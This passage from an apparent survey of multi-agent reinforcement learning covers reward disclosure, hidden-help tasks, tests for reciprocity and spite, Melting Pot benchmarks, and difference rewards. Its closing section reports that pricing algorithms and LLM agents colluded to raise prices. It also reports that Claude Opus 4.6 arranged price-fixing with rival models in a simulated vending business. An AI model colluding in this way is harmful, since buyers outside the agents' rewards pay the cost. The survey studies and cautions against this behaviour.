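The second and third rows are the fairest test of whether estimates can replace disclosure. They can in Clean Up, where the totals are nearly the same. In Escape Room, estimates fail because agents that never leave through the door never learn that leaving earns a reward, so they cannot recognise that another agent is rewarded for leaving. In Commons Harvest, agents can fire a beam that penalises its target by 50, and this large penalty dominates what the reward model learns. Results there also varied enormously between runs, with an average of −1,604.

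Using the estimates in the policy update was more reliable. It still achieved less than using real rewards, but it spread rewards more evenly among the agents. In Clean Up, the poorest agent earned 83 with this version and nothing when agents added the others' rewards, real or estimated, to their own.

Mohamed and colleagues also combined the estimates with inequity aversion. In Clean Up, these agents collected 1,353 in total and the poorest collected 252, compared with 964 and 96 for inequity-averse agents with access to real rewards. This doesn't mean that hiding rewards helps, because the agents using estimates also counted the rewards each agent could expect in future, so one cleaning the river no longer seemed far behind one eating apples. Without this addition, the agents using estimates collected only about half as much in total.

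With that addition, cooperation collapsed when agents saw only a 15-by-15 window around themselves. The critic then estimated other agents' future rewards from parts of the map it might never have observed from their position. Using simple estimates in the policy update still worked with this limited view.

Like RQA, this method keeps less information private than it seems to. During training, each agent receives all of the others' observations and actions, which a competitor may be just as unwilling to share as its reward. The researchers also used all agents' real rewards from trial runs to choose the settings. This matters because few settings worked. In the twelve-agent Escape Room, only two of sixteen versions reached 90% of the best total.

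### When nobody sees the helpful act

Both methods rely on seeing what other agents do. In *The challenge of hidden gifts in multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Malenfant and Richards (2025) study a task where an agent can't see the act that helps it. Two agents move around a small grid with a single key and a door for each agent. An agent earns a reward for opening its own door, and both earn a larger one when both doors are open (0.5 and 1 in the 2026 Reinforcement Learning Journal version). To get the larger reward, the first agent to use the key must drop it for the other.

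Each agent sees only the nine squares around it. When an agent finds the key, it can't tell whether the other agent has already used the key and left it there. An agent that has opened its door loses nothing by dropping the key, and both agents want the collective reward, so the task is not a social dilemma. The difficulty is learning which action led to that reward, because it arrives only after the other agent has found the key and reached its door.

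None of the nine algorithms they first tested learned to do this reliably. All of them opened both doors less often than agents acting at random, which succeeded in only a few percent of episodes. VDN, QMIX and QTRAN, which combine the agents' values into one for the group, stopped dropping the key altogether. MAPPO (a version of PPO with a centralised critic) and independent PPO learners still opened their own doors but rarely helped the other agent.

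Telling the agents whether their door was open and whether they held the key made no real difference. Plain actor-critic agents succeeded much more often than random ones once each agent had a record of its own last action, probably because they could then connect the collective reward with having dropped the key earlier. COMA, MAPPO and QMIX still failed with the same information. Malenfant and Richards suspect that MAPPO failed because PPO limits the size of each policy change, but they did not test this.

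Agents succeeded less often with records of two or four actions than with a record of one, and about as often with records of eight or sixteen. Shuffling the eight-action records brought the success rate close to zero, so the agents depended on the order of the actions as well as the actions themselves.

The successful agents' results varied a lot during training. To make them more stable, Malenfant and Richards add a correction to the policy gradient, inspired by LOLA. If $J_c$ is the expected collective reward, agent 1's update becomes

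$$\mathbb{E}\big[Q_1\,\nabla_{\theta_1}\log\pi_1(a_1\mid o_1) + \Psi\,\nabla_{\theta_1}\nabla_{\theta_2}J_c\big],$$

where $\Psi$ is one divided by the expected log-probability of the agent's final action. The second term should account for how the collective reward changes as agent 2 learns. A version called self-correction replaces agent 2's parameters with agent 1's own, so it needs no access to the other agent.

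The derivation is hard to accept as it stands because it adds a vector to a matrix, which is undefined, and moves a derivative from one factor of a product to the other without justification. The experiments are better evidence. Over 26,000 episodes, plain and corrected agents all reached fairly high success rates, and self-correction gave the most stable results. LOLA reached a similar median rate by the end but was less stable, even though it used the other agent's policy. Self-correction, however, requires that the designer be able to separate the collective reward from the individual ones.

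Reversing the sign of the self-correction term made the agents compete for the key and stop dropping it. So, as in RQA, the same quantity can push learning toward cooperation or rivalry without access to another agent's reward.

It might seem simpler to reward the helpful act directly. Malenfant and Richards tried several changes to the rewards, using plain actor-critic agents with a record of their last action:

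- A reward of 1 for dropping the key after opening the door made the agents learn faster, but they still struggled with the task.
- A penalty for every step an agent held the key after opening its door led agents to avoid the key altogether. The paper gives the penalty as 0.5 in one place and 1 in another. Even at 0.5, a single step cancels the reward for opening the door, so never picking up the key becomes attractive.
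- Small random rewards around the normal ones greatly reduced the success rate.
- Without the collective reward, the agents never learned to help each other. With only the collective reward, they did so much less often, probably because they had less reason to learn to use the key in the first place.

### Inferring, observing or asking

Disclosing rewards would not have solved the key-and-doors task, because each agent's interests were already clear. When agents cooperate poorly, a designer should therefore find out whether they lack information about each other's interests or about the effects of their own actions. If they lack information about the effects of their actions, a record of past actions is easier to try first than negotiating access to another agent's reward.

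If the aim is only to avoid exploitation, observing the other agent's actions may be enough. RQA's running score uses agent 1's own reward and agent 2's moves, and works even if agent 2's goals are unknown. But the harm must show up in agent 1's reward, and agent 1 must know who caused it. Agent 2 must also keep learning long enough to respond to the punishment.

An agent that should actively help another needs to know what counts as help. Inferring this from its own reward makes sense when both agents do the same kind of work, for example when two warehouse robots are rewarded for the same deliveries. It is risky between a buyer and a seller, because an outcome that one values may be a loss for the other. A few disclosed examples of the other agent's rewards could reveal such a mismatch before training, since the designer can check whether the estimated rewards at least have the right sign.

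Full disclosure is most valuable when that check fails, but the agents still need a training objective that uses the disclosed rewards well. Mohamed and colleagues ran a version of Clean Up in which each apple was worth 2 to two of the five agents and 1 to the rest. Social welfare would have been higher if those two had eaten more of the apples, but they ate about as many as the others, even when the agents trained with access to everyone's real rewards.

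RQA and the self-referenced method can both train without the other agents' rewards, but their designers used total rewards to choose the settings. If the other designer refuses to reveal the reward function, agent 1's designer can instead ask for a single total from each trial run, which would be enough to choose the settings and would reveal much less than the function.

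## Testing whether the intended behaviour was learned

After training, a designer knows that the agents have raised the reward they trained on, but not how. Two agents that always cooperate with each other may be reciprocators, or they may cooperate with anyone, and their training curves can look the same. The following tests, in this order, help to tell such cases apart:

1. Freeze the policies and score every agent on its original reward.
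2. Do this for every training run, and report social welfare, each agent's share and the spread between runs.
3. Pair each agent with an unconditional cooperator, an unconditional defector, a selfish learner and agents from other training runs.
4. Remove the disclosed rewards, then replace them with false ones, and repeat the pairings.
5. Check whether the agents gained at the expense of anyone whose reward was not counted.

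The original rewards should be checked first because a modified reward can rise while social welfare falls. Suppose agent 1 trains with a weight of $-1$ in the running example and agent 2 always cooperates. When agent 1 switches from cooperating to defecting, its modified reward rises from 0 to 4, but social welfare falls from 6 to 4. Payments can be misleading in the same way, as with the constant payments of 50 in the Escape Room.

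Different behaviours can also produce the same average welfare. In the running example, an average of 4 could mean that one agent exploits the other in every run, that half the runs end in mutual cooperation and half in mutual defection, or that both agents always choose at random. The designer can identify the first case from the agents' shares and the second from the spread between runs. If the exploiting agent differs from run to run, the designer has to rank the shares within each run before averaging them, or both agents will appear to earn 2.

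For larger groups, Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues (2021), in *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot*, use a single measure of equality:

$$Q = 1 - \frac{\sum_i\sum_j |r_i^+ - r_j^+|}{2m\sum_i r_i^+},$$

where $m$ is the number of agents and $r_i^+$ is agent $i$'s return, with negative returns set to zero. Equal returns give 1. The paper gives 0 as the value when one agent receives everything, but the formula then gives $1/m$, which is 0.5 for two agents. It also gives 1 for both mutual cooperation and mutual defection, so it can't replace the welfare figure.

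The number of runs also matters. If a method fails in one run out of five, three runs will all succeed about half the time, but twenty runs will all succeed only about 1% of the time.

### Partners that reveal a strategy

Fixed programs are useful first partners because any change in the rewards must come from the agent being tested. Baker used such programs to check for reciprocity. The table shows average rewards in the running example over many rounds, with the tested agent's reward first. The reciprocator plays tit-for-tat.

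| Tested agent | With an unconditional cooperator | With an unconditional defector | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unconditional cooperator | 3, 3 | 0, 4 | Cooperates with both |
| Reciprocator | 3, 3 | 1, 1 | Cooperates with the cooperator, defects against the defector after the first round |
| Selfish defector | 4, 0 | 1, 1 | Defects against both |
| Agent willing to pay to lower the other's reward | 4, 0 | 1, 1 | Defects against both |

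The designer needs to test each agent with both a cooperator and a defector, because the first two agents look the same with a cooperator and the last three look the same with a defector.

The designer can test whether the agent can lead a partner toward cooperation by freezing it and pairing it with a selfish learner that keeps updating. If the agent always cooperates, the learner learns to exploit it by defecting, as happened to the fixed cooperator in the RQA experiments. If the agent plays tit-for-tat, the learner gets 3 for steady cooperation and 1 for steady defection. Some starting policies may still keep the learner from discovering that cooperation gives a higher reward, so the designer should try several.

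Testing an agent with partners from other training runs can reveal incompatible habits. Suppose two agents both play tit-for-tat, but one opens by cooperating and the other by defecting. Each then copies the other's last move, so they take turns exploiting each other and average 2 per round instead of the 3 they would get from mutual cooperation. Neither agent is selfish, and testing the first only with a copy of itself would miss the problem.

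### Telling selfishness from spite

The last two rows of the table are identical because defecting raises an agent's payoff by 1 and lowers its partner's by 3. Selfish and spiteful agents both have an incentive to defect, and the game has no action that lowers both payoffs. Since the gradient is $3w - 1$, unconditional defection suggests only that the weight $w$ is below one third.

Playing tit-for-tat against the agent reveals little about its weight $w$. Steady cooperation gives both sides 3 and steady defection gives both 1, so the agent compares $3(1+w)$ with $1+w$ and prefers cooperation whenever $w$ is above $-1$. A moderately spiteful agent could therefore behave like a selfish one.

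A game that separates them needs a costly way to do harm. Let agent 1 choose once, with a partner that cannot respond:

| Agent 1's choice | Agent 1 gets | Agent 2 gets | Agent 1's modified reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help | 2 | 6 | $2 + 6w$ |
| Leave alone | 3 | 3 | $3 + 3w$ |
| Harm | 2 | 0 | $2$ |

A selfish agent leaves its partner alone because helping or harming would lower its own reward by 1. An agent helps if the weight $w$ it places on its partner's reward is above $1/3$ and harms if $w$ is below $-1/3$. There is no next round, so it can't be harming its partner as a punishment or helping it in the hope of a return. The test can detect milder spite if the agent loses less reward by doing harm. If the agent must lose $c$ to reduce its partner's reward by 3, it does so when $w$ is below $-c/3$, so setting $c$ to 0.3 reveals weights below $-0.1$. $c$ must stay above zero, or a selfish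 agent would have no reason to avoid doing harm.

A policy trained only on the prisoner's dilemma has no output for "harm", so a designer who wants to test it on a game with that action has to include the game in training from the start. Training a new agent on the same modified reward would test the reward but not the finished policy. Language models are easier to test because the designer can describe a new game in the prompt.

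Psychologists use similar choices to measure people's social value orientation. In the task described in *The prospect of a fair outcome triggers prosocial behaviour* (2026), participants repeatedly divide resources between themselves and someone else, and their average choices determine an angle $\theta$. People with angles between −12.04° and 22.45° count as individualists, and those below that range as competitive. With $w = \tan\theta$, these limits correspond to weights of about $-0.21$ and $0.41$.

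### Removing and falsifying the disclosure

If the disclosed rewards were part of the agents' observations, the designer can change the disclosed rewards while keeping the policy frozen. If only a critic or an update rule used them, the designer has to train a second group of agents without them.

For policies that observe rewards, the most informative test varies what the agent is told independently of what its partner does. Suppose the designer labels partners as prosocial or selfish and gives each label to both an unconditional cooperator and an unconditional defector. An agent that trusts the label cooperates with the mislabelled defector and gets 0 a round instead of 1. It also defects against the mislabelled cooperator, which lowers welfare from 6 to 4. An agent that uses the label only for its opening move and then responds to its partner's behaviour loses 1 in total against the mislabelled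 defector.

Removing the label during testing can mislead if the policy has never seen an empty input, because it may then behave oddly for reasons unrelated to rewards. The designer can avoid this by leaving the label blank in some training episodes, or by replacing it during testing with one from a different episode. If neither removing nor replacing the label affects the agent's behaviour, disclosure isn't guiding its play, though it may still have influenced training. Checking for that influence requires a comparison with agents trained without disclosure.

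### Unfamiliar partners in Melting Pot

In larger games, two fixed programs can't cover all the ways a partner might behave. Du and colleagues say an agent has to cooperate with like-minded strangers while resisting those that try to exploit it. Melting Pot tests for both abilities with a ready-made set of strangers.

Researchers can train agents in a Melting Pot environment however they like, including by giving them access to each other's rewards. They then test the agents in the same environment with unfamiliar players. Leibo and colleagues trained these players by reinforcement learning to behave in particular ways, such as cleaning the river only if others are cleaning. The tested agents outnumber the unfamiliar players in *resident* tests and are outnumbered in *visitor* tests. In *universalization* tests, copies of a single policy fill every place, which reveals agents that rely on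 others to do a different job. The main score is the average reward of the tested agents. Other players' rewards aren't available during the tests, so policies that need this information do poorly.

In the first results, two of the three learning algorithms scored about as well in stag hunt training with a shared reward as with individual rewards. But when the agents played with strangers, those trained on a shared reward scored closer to random. Leibo and colleagues explain that these agents had learned only to cooperate, so defectors could exploit them. In the river-cleaning game, by contrast, only agents trained on a shared reward did significantly better than random.

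*Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022) expanded the suite to more than 50 environments and 250 tests. Again, selfish agents did better on average and shared rewards helped with river cleaning. But this time shared rewards also gave the best results in the stag hunt and the prisoner's dilemma. The training setup and some of the tests had changed, and each method had only three runs per environment, so the evidence on shared rewards in the stag hunt is mixed.

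That paper also shows how rescaled scores can mislead. In the Coins game, none of the agents learned to cooperate, yet all the methods appeared to do well because the scale started from random play, which earned a large negative reward.

High scores can come from something other than cooperation too. *Melting Pot Contest* (Trivedi, Khan and colleagues, 2024) reports on a 2023 competition with 51 hidden tests in four environments. Of the 23 teams in the final, eight beat the best earlier baseline. The winning team wrote rules for the specific environments. *Beyond the high score* (Tešić, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) compared each entry's results in tests that did and didn't require skills such as reciprocity. The top entries did especially well in tests that required none of these skills, while some lower-scoring entries were better at reciprocity and following conventions. This analysis is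 tentative because it kept only seven of the 16 skill labels, chosen partly because they were associated with lower scores, and some labels applied to few tests.

Counting actions helps distinguish cooperation from general competence. In *SocialJax*, Guo, Shi and colleagues (2025) rebuilt several Melting Pot environments and added a measure of behaviour to each, such as the amount of river cleaned or the number of apples left to regrow. Training is at least 50 times faster than with Melting Pot's standard baselines, which also makes experiments easier to repeat.

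Researchers still use Melting Pot itself. *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner* (2026) reports that, when agents saw only part of their surroundings, its method achieved the highest average performance across one Melting Pot environment and two other test settings. The study is about coordinating with unfamiliar partners, so it provides little evidence about resisting exploitation.

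The Concordia Contest applies the same approach to language models. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) describes the contest's 2024 round, in which 25 teams wrote code around the same model to build agents for situations such as haggling and organising a strike. On a scale from 0 to 1, the agents averaged 0.426, and only five clearly beat a baseline called the rational agent. They had particular trouble persuading others and discouraging antisocial behaviour. Several teams had scored much higher on the public tests, which suggests they had tailored their agents to those tests. The model was Gemma 2 with nine billion parameters, so the scores don't show what current models can do. *CoopEval* (2026) continues this work with language models in four games, including the prisoner's dilemma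 and the traveler's dilemma.

### Free-riding under a shared reward

Tests may also show that a group does well even though one member does nothing. An agent gains nothing from such free-riding when the reward is shared, but it can still learn to free-ride because credit assignment is difficult.

Suppose both agents in the running example train on the total reward. If only one cooperates, both receive 4. Cooperating adds 2 on average, but a single round doesn't show this. In a group of ten where each cooperator adds 2 and everyone cooperates half the time, the other nine agents' choices make the total vary with a standard deviation of 3, which is more than an agent's own effect. If one agent becomes competent first, its partner's clumsy attempts to help may lower the total, and the partner then learns not to interfere.

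Difference rewards address this by comparing the shared reward with what it would have been if the agent had acted differently:

$$D_i = R(s, a) - R\big(s, (a_{-i}, c_i)\big).$$

Here $R$ is the shared reward, $a$ contains all agents' actions, $a_{-i}$ contains the actions of all agents except $i$, and $c_i$ is a default action for agent $i$. In the running example, if the default is defection, an agent gets 2 for cooperating and 0 for defecting, whatever its partner does.

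Choosing a default can be awkward, so in *Difference rewards policy gradients*, Castellini, Devlin and colleagues (2022) instead subtract the average over the agent's own policy. An agent that cooperates half the time then gets $+1$ for cooperating and $-1$ for defecting. They prove that this leaves the expected gradient unchanged when agents see the full state, but the proof doesn't carry over to agents with partial views. They also argue that subtracting the average makes the gradient estimates less noisy.

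The experiments tested the method with three, five and eight agents on small grids, using 30 runs for each setting. When agents had to spread out over several landmarks, the method outperformed the other policy-gradient methods, but by a smaller margin with more agents. When agents chased randomly moving prey, independent learners did almost as well, probably because each agent could contribute without much coordination.

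The method requires more disclosure than an ordinary shared reward, because the training algorithm also needs the rewards that would have followed actions the agents didn't take. A second version learns to predict these from observed rewards and generally performed about as well as the version given the true reward function. In a separate check, random errors in the rewards mostly cancelled out, but replacing some rewards with zero distorted the result, so missing disclosures could do more damage than slightly inaccurate ones.

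Difference rewards cannot resolve a social dilemma by themselves. If agent 1 applies the formula to its own original reward, it still scores $-1$ for cooperating when the default action is to defect. But the same comparison is a good test for free-riding. The designer replaces one trained agent at a time with a program that takes the default action and measures how much social welfare falls. If welfare doesn't fall, that agent was contributing nothing, or another agent could take over its work.

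### Whose welfare was counted

Social welfare, as defined here, covers only the agents in the game, and many scores cover only some of those agents. Trivedi and colleagues define welfare as the sum of all players' returns, but the contest ranked teams only by their own agents' returns, so a team could gain by taking reward from strangers. Leibo and colleagues also measured the strangers' returns, which were usually higher when the tested agents had trained on a shared reward. In Chicken, the strangers earned much more in total, but their returns were slightly less equal, probably because not all of them could find a cooperator to exploit.

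Cooperation between sellers can harm buyers, who don't appear in the agents' rewards at all. In the quantity-setting market from earlier, two sellers with the same weight $w$ each produce $1/(3+w)$. Buyers' surplus is the difference between what buyers were willing to pay and what they paid, which here equals half the square of total output:

| Weight of both sellers | Price | Sellers' total profit | Buyers' surplus | Sum |
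|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.250 | 0.125 | 0.375 |
| 0 | 0.33 | 0.222 | 0.222 | 0.444 |
| −1/3 | 0.25 | 0.188 | 0.281 | 0.469 |

When the weight rises from 0 to 1, sellers gain 0.028 and buyers lose 0.097. A designer who counts only the agents' rewards would rate the most harmful setting in the table as the best.

Sellers can also learn to keep prices high without any change to their rewards. The best-known demonstration is *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020), in which pairs of value-based Q-learning algorithms repeatedly set prices in a simulated market. They couldn't communicate, yet they typically earned 70% to 90% of the extra profit that a perfect cartel would have made. When the researchers forced one algorithm to cut its price, the other cut its own, and both then gradually returned to high prices.

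Language models can also collude. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) found that pricing agents quickly reached prices above the competitive level without being told to collude, and that seemingly harmless changes to the prompt affected how high prices went. *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (Agrawal, Teo and colleagues, 2025) found that sellers colluded more when they could message each other, and that the tendency varied between models. *Opus 4.6 on Vending-Bench* (Andon Labs, 2026) reported that Claude Opus 4.6, instructed to do whatever it took to maximise its bank balance, arranged price-fixing with competing models in a simulated vending-machine business. All of this evidence comes from simulations.

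The algorithms in Calvano and colleagues' experiment would pass a test for reciprocity, since they cooperate with a cooperative partner and punish one that undercuts them. For pricing agents, a designer should treat passing this test as a warning of possible collusion, and compare the prices buyers pay with those that selfish sellers would charge if they competed only once.
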